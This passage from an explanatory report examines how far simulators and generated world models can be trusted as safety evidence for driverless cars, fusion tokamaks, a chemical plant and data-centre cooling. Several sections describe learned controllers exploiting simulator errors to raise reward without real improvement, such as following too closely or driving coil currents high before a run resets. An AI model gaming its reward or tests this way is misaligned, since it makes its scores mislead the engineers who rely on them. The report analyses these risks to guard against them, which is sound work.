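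Developers could check parts of such a scene. They could park a car with the full set of sensors in a safari park and compare its scans of real elephants with generated ones. They could also leave a rare event that their fleet has recorded, such as a loose horse, out of the model's training data. They would then test whether the driving software reacts to generated horses as it did to real ones. This would measure how well the model simulates unfamiliar things in general, although it would be hard to remove every horse from the videos used to train Genie 3. Neither check would show how an elephant reacts to an approaching taxi.

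A failure in a generated scene is useful even without this evidence. If the taxi drives straight at the elephant, engineers can examine why and may find a real fault. If it is a false alarm, they lose some time. A pass is useful only as evidence about the real car.

### Why generated driving can be too safe

Unusual actions cause the same difficulty as unusual objects. People drive carefully most of the time, so recorded drives contain few examples of a car mounting the kerb or swerving into oncoming traffic. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that world models trained only on such recordings simulate hazardous driving poorly. Vista, an earlier model, failed to follow a command to steer off the road.

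This kind of error is especially harmful in a safety test. If a faulty controller steers towards a cyclist but the world model generates a car that stays in its lane, the controller passes a test it should have failed.

Yang and colleagues added examples of bad driving to their training data from the hand-built simulator CARLA, where crashes cause no real damage. Some of the simulated cars drove with random steering and speed. The training set had 88,000 CARLA clips, 85,000 real clips with recorded actions and 4 million other driving videos, each about five seconds long.

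To measure the effect, the team gave the models real paths from 540 samples of Waymo's public driving data and measured how far the path in each generated video departed from the one given. Real video scores 0.58 rather than zero because the measurement is imperfect. Vista scored 1.89. The new model scored 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, so training on examples of bad driving also helped it follow the paths of good drivers.

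The evidence that the model simulates hazardous driving accurately is weaker. The team had no real videos of the same dangerous manoeuvres for comparison, so it asked people which generated videos looked more realistic and followed the commanded path better. Most chose the new model's. People can tell whether a car has left the road, but they are unlikely to notice that a real car would have hit the barrier half a second sooner.

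Another experiment came closer to testing whether a world model's verdicts are correct. The team took 300 difficult scenarios in which one of two driving systems succeeded and the other failed. The world model generated a video of each system's planned path, and a second network rated the videos to choose between them. Always choosing correctly would have scored 94.2 points, while each system alone scored about 47. The new model scored 74.1, which implies that it chose correctly about 78% of the time. Vista scored 59.2, which implies about 63%, not far above guessing. The correct answers came from a benchmark based on recorded drives, not from driving the two systems on a road.

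The model learned about road departures and collisions largely from CARLA, so it may reproduce CARLA's errors in more realistic-looking images.

### Driving inside generated worlds

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving world models on 24 measures, from image sharpness to whether a car could drive in them. No model was best on every measure. Ten people rated the videos, giving average scores of only 2 to 3 out of 10 for realism, physical plausibility and safe behaviour.

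In the closed-loop test, a trained driving network used generated images to choose where to go, and the world model then generated the next images from the car's new position. The run ended if the car hit something, left the road or ran out of time. In the open-loop version, the network's choices did not move the car, and the team scored each plan over a short period for collisions, progress and comfort.

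| World model | Open-loop driving score | Average share of route driven in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 71.2% | 6.9% |
| DreamForge | 75.5% | 10.2% |
| DrivingSphere | 76.0% | 11.0% |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 78.9% | 12.3% |
| RLGF | 78.5% | 13.5% |

*Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, states that even the best models complete fewer than 14% of routes. The figure is the average share of a route's length that the car covered before the run ended, not the share of routes it finished. It is based on only five driving sequences, on maps of Boston and Singapore. The main image-quality tests covered six models, but only two of them, MagicDrive and DreamForge, have closed-loop results.

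Kong and colleagues attribute the drop from the open-loop scores to a lack of physical and causal consistency in the generated worlds. This probably explains part of the drop, but some would occur even in a perfect simulator. A car that gets through 95% of four-second stretches without a failure would get through two minutes only about 21% of the time. The driving network may also have been poor at closed-loop driving. The benchmark includes no result for the same network on the same routes with real images, so nobody can tell how many of the failures the world models caused.

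The perception tests isolate the images better. When Liang and colleagues applied an object detector trained on real images to the generated ones, it scored between 22% and 33%, compared with a reference maximum of 45%. OpenDWM produced the most realistic-looking cars and pedestrians overall but had the lowest detection score of the six models. A developer who chose a world model by looking at the videos could therefore pick one in which the car's software would detect objects poorly.

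These generated images are harder for the software to interpret than real ones and would probably cause more false alarms, whereas the model car's simulated depth sensor caused false passes because its readings were too clean. But if every car soon crashes in a simulator, the tests can't show that any of them is safe.

All of these are research models, and Waymo's may be far better because the company has much more driving data and started from Genie 3, a more capable model than most academic groups have. Waymo could show this by publishing the same measurements for its own model, along with the result for real images, which WorldLens does not include.

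### A ladder of checks

Testers normally trust the simulator and doubt the controller, but when the simulator is a world model, both are neural networks that nobody has fully checked. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that a world model should pass a series of checks before anyone uses its results as safety evidence. They adapted the idea from existing simulator standards and arranged the checks as a ladder, with each level requiring the ones below it. The right-hand column applies the ladder to the pedestrian behind the van.

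| Level | What the developer has to show | In the pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable | The van and the pedestrian look real |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to suitably different futures | The scene approaches more slowly when the car brakes |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses anything outside them | Generated braking matches measurements on dry city streets for four seconds; the simulator refuses to run the test on ice |
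| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the controller caused a failure | Testers can distinguish late braking from a pedestrian who jumped two metres between frames |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, simulated results predict real ones | Cars that stop in the simulator also stop on a track |

L0 and L1 support no claim about safety. A world model can react to every command and still show the car stopping in half the real distance. L2 is the first level that requires a comparison with reality, and passing a simulated test counts as safety evidence only at L4.

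L2 matters because no engineer designed a world model's operating domain. The conditions the model can handle depend on its training data, but it will generate a street even in conditions it has not learned. Oefinger and colleagues also apply this to actions. A model trained on careful drivers has learned the consequences of careful driving, so a test of a reckless controller may fall outside its limits even on a familiar street. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier models.

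Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to Vista and a newer model, Epona. They gave each model 400 commands, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and used a separate network to work out from the generated video what the car had done.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Difference from real video, measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
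| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista generated more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better. Both matched the commanded manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, so both reached L1. A developer choosing by image quality would have picked the model that followed commands less accurately.

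Two models can show that image quality and action-following can diverge, but not how often they do. The two were also only about 5% apart on the standard measure of image quality. The difference in action-following is more convincing because it is large and appears in every measure. The separate network's average error on real video was 0.77 metres, too small to explain a gap of more than two metres.

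Both models were poor at starting and stopping, which are essential in a safety test. A taxi braking at 7 m/s² from 30 miles an hour takes 1.9 seconds to stop, and Vista would exceed the error limit before then. Epona stayed within the limit for 3.2 seconds, but even that may overstate how long it is accurate enough for this purpose. The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of an American traffic lane, and much smaller distances can separate a close call from a collision. In the earlier calculation for Santa Monica, a car approaching at 15 miles an hour would have stopped 0.6 metres short of the child.

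Nobody has yet taken either model beyond this point. Oefinger and colleagues measured how long the models followed commands, but they did not compare the generated reactions with real ones, which L2 requires. They say there is no general method for defining a world model's limits and reliably detecting when a test falls outside them. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce. Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as a first proposal and have not shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

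The ladder would exclude many scenes that Waymo advertises. For example, Waymo's fleet has not encountered an elephant, so under L2 the simulator should give no verdict on that scene. Waymo could reply that Genie 3's training videos extend the limits far beyond what its cars have recorded. That argument is reasonable for camera images, but much less reasonable for lidar or for how an animal responds to a car.

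L4 also needs a stricter test than the correlation between simulated and real results that Oefinger and colleagues suggest. Suppose a simulated car always stops exactly 2 metres earlier than the real one. The correlation between their stopping positions is 1, yet every simulated stop less than 2 metres short of a pedestrian is a false pass, because the real car would hit the pedestrian. Developers should also report how often the simulated and real verdicts differ, and in which direction.

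### What developers' realism figures measure

Some developers do publish figures for their simulators. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. The company's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that realism should mean that a truck drives the same way in the simulator as on the road, however the images look. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines the score as

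(1 − average relative distance) × 100,

where the distance is between the paths of the real and simulated trucks. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi rewinds a recorded highway drive to a chosen moment, copies the sensor data into the simulator and lets the simulated truck drive on from there.

Running the driving software in a closed loop and comparing matching runs is a much better test of a generated world than image quality. Urtasun also rightly warns against comparing only overall statistics, which can match even when the failures differ.

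But the score is not a count of passes and fails. Urtasun does not define "relative" in the post. If it means relative to the distance travelled, a truck at 65 miles an hour covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, and an error of 0.3% is about 1.7 metres. An error of that size hardly matters on an empty road, but it could determine whether the truck clips a car on the shoulder.

An average can also hide a few bad runs. If the simulated truck is 0.1% off in 99 runs and 20% off in the hundredth, the score is still 99.7%. In that run, the real truck might have braked for something the simulator failed to reproduce. Waabi's five published examples are lane changes, merges and an exit ramp, all of which the truck handled well. At least for emergencies, they only weakly support Urtasun's statement that the score is "irrefutable evidence" of a faithful simulator.

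NVIDIA makes a more limited claim for AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that it supplies with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes. It says simulated drives reduced the variance of important real-world measurements by up to 83%. The figure comes from the study by Luo and colleagues described earlier, which measured the car's distance from the centre of its lane and its closest distance to another vehicle. The reduction ranged from 69.5% to 82.9% across junctions and curved roads.

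Both measurements are distances, and the study estimated their averages. A high correlation for the average gap between cars doesn't show that the simulator predicts which drives end in a near miss. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues compared open-loop simulation, which needs less computation, with closed-loop simulation at junctions. The correlation was only about 0.43 for near misses, defined as moments when the car was less than a second from a collision. By their formula, even unlimited open-loop simulation would reduce the variance by only 18%. The experiment involved no real car, so it doesn't measure AlpaSim's reality gap, but it shows that the correlation between two kinds of test can be much weaker for near misses than for average distances.

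NVIDIA's figures and Waabi's score both come from reconstructions of recorded drives, so neither applies to a generated scene, such as an encounter with an elephant. This distinction is becoming easier to miss as developers combine reconstruction and generation. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a process that starts from reconstructed scenes, uses world models to generate new weather and rare events, and tests the driving software in AlpaSim. A correlation measured on the original scenes does not necessarily hold for the generated versions.

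NVIDIA now also uses AlpaSim for training. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, from mid-2026, announces AlpaGym, a system in which driving networks learn by trial and error inside the simulator, and a public contest that scores them in the same simulator. Such training can make a car safer, because the network is trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. But the network can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by following too closely because simulated brakes work a little too well. Its simulated score would then rise without any improvement on the road. Developers would need to measure the correlation between simulated and real results again with the retrained network, preferably on real drives that weren't used in its training.

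## Learned controllers in a fusion machine, a chemical plant and data centre cooling

Industrial controllers trained in a simulator can exploit its errors, just as driving networks can. Several have nevertheless run real equipment, including a fusion machine, a distillation column and data centre cooling systems. Some engineers relied heavily on the simulator, while others put more trust in limits on what the controller could do, or in separate equipment that could take over.

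### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe it as a loop. At each step the controller receives measurements and chooses an action, such as a valve setting. The equipment responds, and a formula written by the engineers turns the result into a number, the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to maximize

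E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

the expected total reward, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For the chemical reactor, engineers might give 1 point for every second within a degree of the target temperature and take away 1,000 for exceeding the limit. They don't have to say how the valve should move.

An untrained controller acts more or less at random and fails many times before it improves, which is unacceptable in a real reactor. Meta (2022) gave a similar reason for simulating its data centres, where a miscalculation during a live experiment could cut the power. Simulators can also run in parallel, and the fusion controllers described below trained on 5,000 copies of their simulator at once.

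Training takes so many trials that developers may have to give up some accuracy for speed. In the fusion simulator that Tracey and colleagues used, one second of operation took about five hours to compute on a single processor core. They made training two to three times faster by accepting a larger numerical error at each step, after checking that this barely changed the simulated results. A much more detailed simulator might have been too slow to train in.

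### How training selects for simulator errors

Suppose engineers train 100 controllers for the reactor and keep the one with the largest simulated safety margin, which is how far the temperature stays below its limit when hot feed arrives. All 100 have a real margin of 4 degrees, but their simulated margins have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 degrees on average, so the controller they keep has an average simulated margin of about 6.5 degrees, although its real margin is 4.

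This effect can make a false pass likely. Suppose all 100 controllers would in reality exceed the limit by 2 degrees. A controller picked at random has a 2.3% chance of passing in the simulator. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the engineers would choose one that passed. Running it again in the same simulator would not expose the mistake.

Choosing the controller that performs best in simulation is still worthwhile when the controllers really differ. If their real margins vary as much as the simulator's errors do, the chosen controller will on average be 1.8 degrees better than a typical one, although it will look 3.5 degrees better in simulation.

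Reinforcement learning makes a long series of small changes to one controller and keeps those that raise the simulated reward. A change can raise the reward by improving control or by exploiting an error in the simulator, and the algorithm does not distinguish between the two. The figure of 2.5 is therefore only an illustration, and training may exploit larger errors than selection from 100 random controllers would.

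Tracey and colleagues recognized one such risk in their own method. To save time, they split long simulated experiments into shorter pieces and reset the currents in the magnet coils at the start of each. A controller could have learned to drive the currents dangerously high just before a piece ended, since no consequence would follow. They saw no sign of this, probably because some of the training still used whole experiments.

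The controller that wrongly passed would have only a 2.3% chance of passing in a second simulator with independent errors. But if the engineers train another controller and try again after each failure, they start to select for the second simulator's errors too. After 30 attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is about 50%, so a final test is most informative when nobody has used it to choose the controller.

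### Varying the simulator during training

Engineers can make a simulator's errors harder for the controller to exploit by changing the simulator between runs. If the simulated reactor valve always responds after one second, the controller can learn to open it at the last moment. If the delay varies between half a second and four seconds, and the controller is not told the value, it has to open the valve earlier. Researchers call this domain randomization, or parameter variation.

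In the example of the 100 controllers, suppose varying the simulator averages away three-quarters of the variance of its errors. Their standard deviation halves, and so does the winner's exaggerated advantage, from 2.5 degrees to 1.25. The remaining errors come from whatever the engineers did not vary. If no simulated valve ever sticks completely, the controller gets no practice with a stuck valve, even if it has trained with many different delays.

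Parameter variation also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every disturbance up to a stated bound. Training usually rewards average performance over the varied conditions, so a controller can still do badly under a rare combination of them.

### The TCV tokamak in Lausanne

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reported that a neural network trained entirely in a simulator had controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center.

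The network received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It had little time to correct mistakes because a vertically stretched plasma, though it holds its heat better, is unstable. Without control, any vertical displacement in the most demanding test would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds, or about seven of the network's time steps.

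The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel, the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, and the total current in the plasma. It did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, the team represented the effects of this spreading with a few adjustable numbers, and varied three of them between runs: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly the current was concentrated in the middle. They took the ranges from past experiments and did not give the network the values. They also added measurement noise, delays and voltage offsets like those of the real equipment.

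The team knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they ended any run that entered them and gave the network a large penalty. With this technique, which they called "learned-region avoidance", the network can't exploit the simulator's errors in those regions. They used a similar penalty for a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when a coil current changed direction, so the team penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to apply a higher voltage to get through the change.

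With this technique, the simulator only needs to be accurate in the regions the controller enters. But the technique works only for inaccuracies that the engineers know about. The penalties also apply only during training, so nothing in this method stops the network from entering a forbidden region once it is running the machine.

The network worked on TCV without any adjustment after training. In the first demonstration, it changed the plasma's current, position and shape over about a second. The team wanted errors below 5 kiloamperes in the current and 2 centimetres in the shape, and the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Other networks produced more unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

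These results are good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for precise control, partly because engineers had long used the same magnetic equations to design ordinary tokamak controllers. The results are much weaker evidence about rare failures because the experiments were few and short.

Degrave and colleagues warned that their learned controllers might not prevent disruptions, in which the machine suddenly loses control of the plasma. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they advised a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock. TCV's conventional controller created each plasma and held it steady before the network took over.

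Some small errors persisted throughout the network's time in control. A network with memory could have corrected them, but Degrave and colleagues warned that it might adapt too closely to the simulator. In the follow-up study, Tracey and colleagues calculated the average error in the plasma current so far and gave it to the network as an extra measurement. This greatly reduced the persistent error in simulation, and gave the network less opportunity to learn the simulator's peculiarities than memory would have.

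### Tokamak control in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence on parameter variation comes from DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained two generations of controllers in a simulator that did include the spread of heat.

For the first generation of controllers, they varied the plasma's starting temperature but left out the external heating, so the plasma cooled during every training run. On the real machine, one of these controllers kept a strongly heated plasma centred for several seconds, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. The plasma's pressure was higher than in the reference case, and the controller used 15% less total coil current.

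For the second generation of controllers, the team kept the temperature and density constant within each run and varied them widely between runs. These controllers held the plasma's shape to within 1.5 centimetres and its centre to within 1 centimetre, and changes in heating did not visibly affect its position. The improvement probably came from the new training conditions, although the team also changed the reference experiments and some of the sensors.

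The X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, had a larger height error, typically about 4 centimetres. The team attributes most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the machine, including the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control.

The team first ran the network with DIII-D's conventional system for fast vertical stabilization on, and later switched that system off during an experiment with no loss of control. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any condition outside the range of parameters used in training as a failure and trigger machine protection.

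Another DIII-D experiment tested a controller for how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), the controller followed its targets noticeably better in simulation than on the machine, where steady errors persisted. In simulation it received smooth rotation estimates calculated with an offline method, but on the machine it received noisy live estimates. The simulator also left out delays in the equipment.

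In China, Xing, Ma and colleagues checked their simulator against two real experiments before using it (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). In one experiment, the real plasma had only wobbled, but the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control under the simulator's original settings. The match improved after the team added realistic noise and multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one experiment and 2.3 for the other. Since they chose the factors separately for each experiment, the improvement partly reflects fitting to those experiments.

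For a more independent check, the team next trained a controller on a reconstruction of one experiment and tested it on a reconstruction of another. The learned controller used about a third less voltage than the conventional one, though it followed the target less closely. It then controlled the real plasma's height in more than ten experiments. In seven that the team analysed in detail, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the conventional controller's, and it again used less voltage.

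The learned controller ran only in a preset window, 200 milliseconds long in one example, and then the conventional system took over again. Of 251 earlier experiments on the machine, 95 had ended in disruptions, mostly after the plasma escaped vertically. Ten successful windows would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per window, so they could not show that the learned controller would reduce disruptions.

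*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller on a longer task, in simulation only. The controller, designed for the Chinese tokamak EAST, starts with a small plasma and builds it up to its full current and final shape. Over 1,024 sets of targets, it reached the intended type of shape in 86% of runs and kept it to the end in 58%. At the highest currents, it kept the shape to the end in only 28% of runs. The team thinks many of these high-current targets are physically impossible without extra heating, in which case the controller is not the cause of some failures. The controller is meant for planning experiments. If a plan worked in simulation but failed on the real machine, it would mainly waste machine time, provided the conventional controls and protection still worked.

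Learned control of tokamaks is still mostly experimental. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise control on TCV with a different neural network method, but leaves routine operation to future work.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A learned controller has been in routine use for longer at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and separates it from chemicals with similar boiling points in a distillation column. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, but changes in the weather and the supply of waste heat disturb the level. The plant's automatic controls had not managed the two main valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand.

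The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller for these valves with a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three steps. Engineers first built a model of the plant in a simulator and trained the controller there. They then assessed its decisions using plant data and the staff's experience, and operators entered its recommended valve settings by hand. After these checks, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days from 17 January 2022.

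The second step is valuable because it tests the controller on the real column while a person can still refuse a bad setting. It is less useful for unfamiliar actions. Plant staff said the controller sometimes moved the valves in ways no human would have thought of. Past records contain few examples of such moves, so engineers would have had little data to check whether the simulator predicted their effects correctly. An operator has no experience of them either, but has to decide whether a strange setting is useful or dangerous.

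Operators had doubts during the 35 days, and a manager got several calls asking whether it was all right to stop the controller. Staff could switch it off at any time and return to the plant's normal control system, and the plant also had separate safety instrumentation. The manager cited both when asked about the risk.

After a maintenance shutdown, Yokogawa installed a revised version in April 2022. It ran for almost a year before the companies agreed to officially adopt the technology, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. The company says the controller is still in use, keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level and has cut steam use by 40%.

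All of this comes from the companies involved. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 trade-press account, is also sponsored by Yokogawa. The companies' accounts do not give the simulator's measured error or say how many times operators intervened or the safety equipment acted. The plant manager's statement that the controller is "100%" reliable expresses confidence and is not a measurement.

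The long period of use is still meaningful evidence, because a controller that constantly upset the column would probably not have stayed in use. If it had caused no dangerous situation in its first year, the 3/n rule would put the rate at no more than about three a year. Three a year would be far too high for a chemical plant without any other protection. The 35-day trial adds little to this estimate because it used an earlier version.

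### Data centre cooling with a simulator

Data centres give engineers more time to react than a tokamak does, but overheating can still damage or shut down servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that has run in a pilot since 2021. The controller adjusts only how much air the fans supply to the servers.

The simulator uses physical equations and details of the building, its equipment and the weather. Each training run starts from a real recorded state. The controller tries different amounts of air, and the simulator predicts the resulting temperatures and energy use. Meta trained the controller offline because experimenting in a live data centre might overheat the servers.

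Meta reports that the controller cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures stayed within specification. Meta was extending the method to its other data centres in 2024.

A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so the 20% energy saving required slowing the fans by only about 7%. On average, the controller therefore probably stayed close to conditions Meta had records for, which makes the simulator easier to check, although the changes may have been larger in some weather.

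Meta also says that simulation makes the controller more reliable in unusual events and allows quick installation in new data centres. The pilot does not provide enough support for these claims. The simulator can model a heatwave that never occurred, but nobody can check the result against real measurements. A new data centre likewise has no operating records to check its simulator against.

### Cooling real buildings without a simulator

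DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, on two cooling plants, one at a university and one in a commercial building (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). They had no accurate simulator of either plant. Their controller instead learned from operating records and from its own decisions, and they retrained it every day.

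Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. It considered only those that satisfied 59 limits on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. The controller kept a combination only if each prediction satisfied

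μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and u is the limit. When the networks disagreed, the controller therefore had to leave a wider margin. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another to learn more.

The building's management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen settings and could change them. If no combination satisfied all the limits, or if a measurement went too far outside them, control returned automatically to the ordinary rule-based system. Either company could switch the learned controller off, and a person at Trane had to switch it back on.

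The controller could check its own actions against their limits before acting, so it was certain to obey those limits. It could only predict whether a water temperature would stay within its limit. It met limits of this kind about as often as the rule-based system did, and both sometimes broke them, partly because the team had set some of them too tightly.

The team alternated the two systems daily for three months at each site and compared them under similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

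The study also showed that a simulator can predict past records accurately and still be useless for choosing new settings. The rule-based system had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions, so early versions of the networks could predict the records while ignoring the settings.

The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as raising a chiller's temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They made this the main test for adopting a new version, even when the new version predicted past data slightly less accurately. A simulator needs the same kind of check because a learned controller will choose actions that the old one never took.

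### Later results in data centres

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trained their controller from operating records, with a learned model of how heat moves through the server room. It controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. By the 3/n rule, the true violation rate could still be as high as one every four weeks of operation.

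Zhan and colleagues argue that simulators of server rooms have large, unavoidable errors, and that controllers trained in them have hardly ever succeeded in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but its controller changed one airflow setting. A room with 11 cooling units has 22 settings that affect one another, so a simulator that is good enough for Meta's task can be inadequate for controlling such a room.

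Other researchers propose more gradual steps between training and live control. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a sequence for liquid-cooled data centres that starts with a simulator and built-in limits, then moves to a physical test rig. The controller next runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions have no effect. Finally, it controls a small, non-critical part of the system under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal bad sensor data or absurd decisions, but it has the same weakness as replaying a recorded drive, because the equipment never responds to the controller's decisions. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) would partly address this with a digital twin that evaluates decisions before the data centre carries them out, although the twin's accuracy limits how reliable that check can be.

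The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real installations has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### What each safety claim relied on

| Case | Role of the simulator | Limits on the controller | What could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Trained the controller | Penalties, during training only | Fallback controller or interlock advised for less tolerant machines |
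| DIII-D | Trained the controller | Range of commands to the coils | Conventional vertical stabilization could stay on |
| EXL-50U | Trained and compared controllers | One coil voltage, in a preset window | Conventional control after the window |
| ENEOS Materials | Trained the controller | Two valves | Operators, normal control system, safety instrumentation |
| Meta | Trained the controller | One airflow setting | Not described |
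| Trane buildings | None | 59 limits on actions, 24 on predicted measurements | Building safety checks, rule-based control, operators |

The simulator mattered most on TCV, where one network controlled every coil and nobody could have intervened by hand within a millisecond. But the team claimed only accurate control in short experiments and explicitly declined to promise that no disruption would occur. At Meta, the narrow task reduced the harm a simulator error could do. The Trane buildings show that a team can make a reasonable case for a learned controller without a simulator if it can limit the controller's actions and return quickly to the old system.

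Of the industrial sites, the chemical plant could do the most harm. Its manager cited the safety instrumentation and the ability to switch back, and did not mention the simulator's accuracy. That was sensible, but the companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge how strong the protection is.

### How a protection layer lowers the accuracy the simulator needs

A protection layer is separate equipment that detects a dangerous condition and makes the machine safe, whatever the controller is doing. In the reactor, it could be a second thermometer wired to a valve that floods the vessel with coolant. Let d be the number of dangerous situations that the controller causes per year, and q the probability that the protection fails when it is needed. If the two are independent, the accident rate is

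d · q.

Suppose the plant's owner will accept one accident in 10,000 years. Without protection, the controller is allowed to cause a dangerous situation only once in 10,000 years, and by the 3/n rule it would take 30,000 plant-years without a dangerous situation to demonstrate this. If the protection fails once in 1,000 times, the controller is allowed to cause a dangerous situation once every ten years. Demonstrating that takes 30 such plant-years, which ten similar plants could provide in three years.

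The simulator's task becomes easier in the same proportion, because it no longer has to support a claim about events that happen once in 10,000 years. If the simulator wrongly passes a controller that then overheats the reactor, the plant now usually loses a day's production rather than suffering an explosion. A thermometer and a valve are far simpler to analyse than a neural network, so engineers can establish q separately, under the functional safety standards for such equipment.

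Some accuracy remains essential, particularly about how fast things go wrong. Suppose engineers estimate that a server room warms by half a degree a minute after a bad decision, and the backup cooling needs four minutes to take effect. The protection must then act at least 2 degrees below the limit. If the room actually warms by a degree a minute, a 2-degree margin will let it exceed the limit by 2 degrees. The engineers can measure the rate of warming in a supervised test, without an accurate simulator of everything else.

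The calculation also fails if the controller and the protection can fail from the same cause. If 1% of dangerous situations begin with a faulty thermometer that both use, the protection will fail in at least those cases. This raises q from 0.1% to about 1.1% and makes accidents 11 times as common.

The Trane buildings show how this could happen. Temperature sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the team used to check the limit of 45°F. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which made the main sensor read exactly 45°F. This was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if it had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been over the limit and a safety check using the same sensor would have missed it.

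Training can also weaken the protection if the simulator includes the emergency coolant valve and the reward does not penalize its use. The controller may then learn to run the reactor close to the limit and rely on the valve, which raises the value of d, possibly enough to cancel the benefit. Engineers can prevent this by ending the training run with a large penalty whenever the protection acts, as the TCV team did for other unwanted conditions.

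Protection also needs a safe state and enough time to reach it. A distillation column can usually return to its old control system, and a building can tolerate a few minutes of poor cooling. A tokamak has only milliseconds, and ending the plasma abruptly can itself damage the machine. For a driverless car, the added difficulty is detecting danger. A second thermometer can detect an overheating reactor, but a car's protection system has to recognize a pedestrian behind a van, so it needs its own perception, which must not fail in the same conditions as the main system's.

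## Power plants that behaved differently from their approved models

Solar plants, wind farms and large batteries connect to the grid through conventional control software, which engineers wrote rather than trained from data. Their performance is still useful evidence about simulation, because American grid planners approved plants based partly on simulation models that the owners submitted. Short circuits on the real grid then tested many of those plants at once. In Texas on 9 May 2021, the state grid lost about a quarter of its solar output after a brief fault that the plants should have withstood.

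### Inverters and the models planners use

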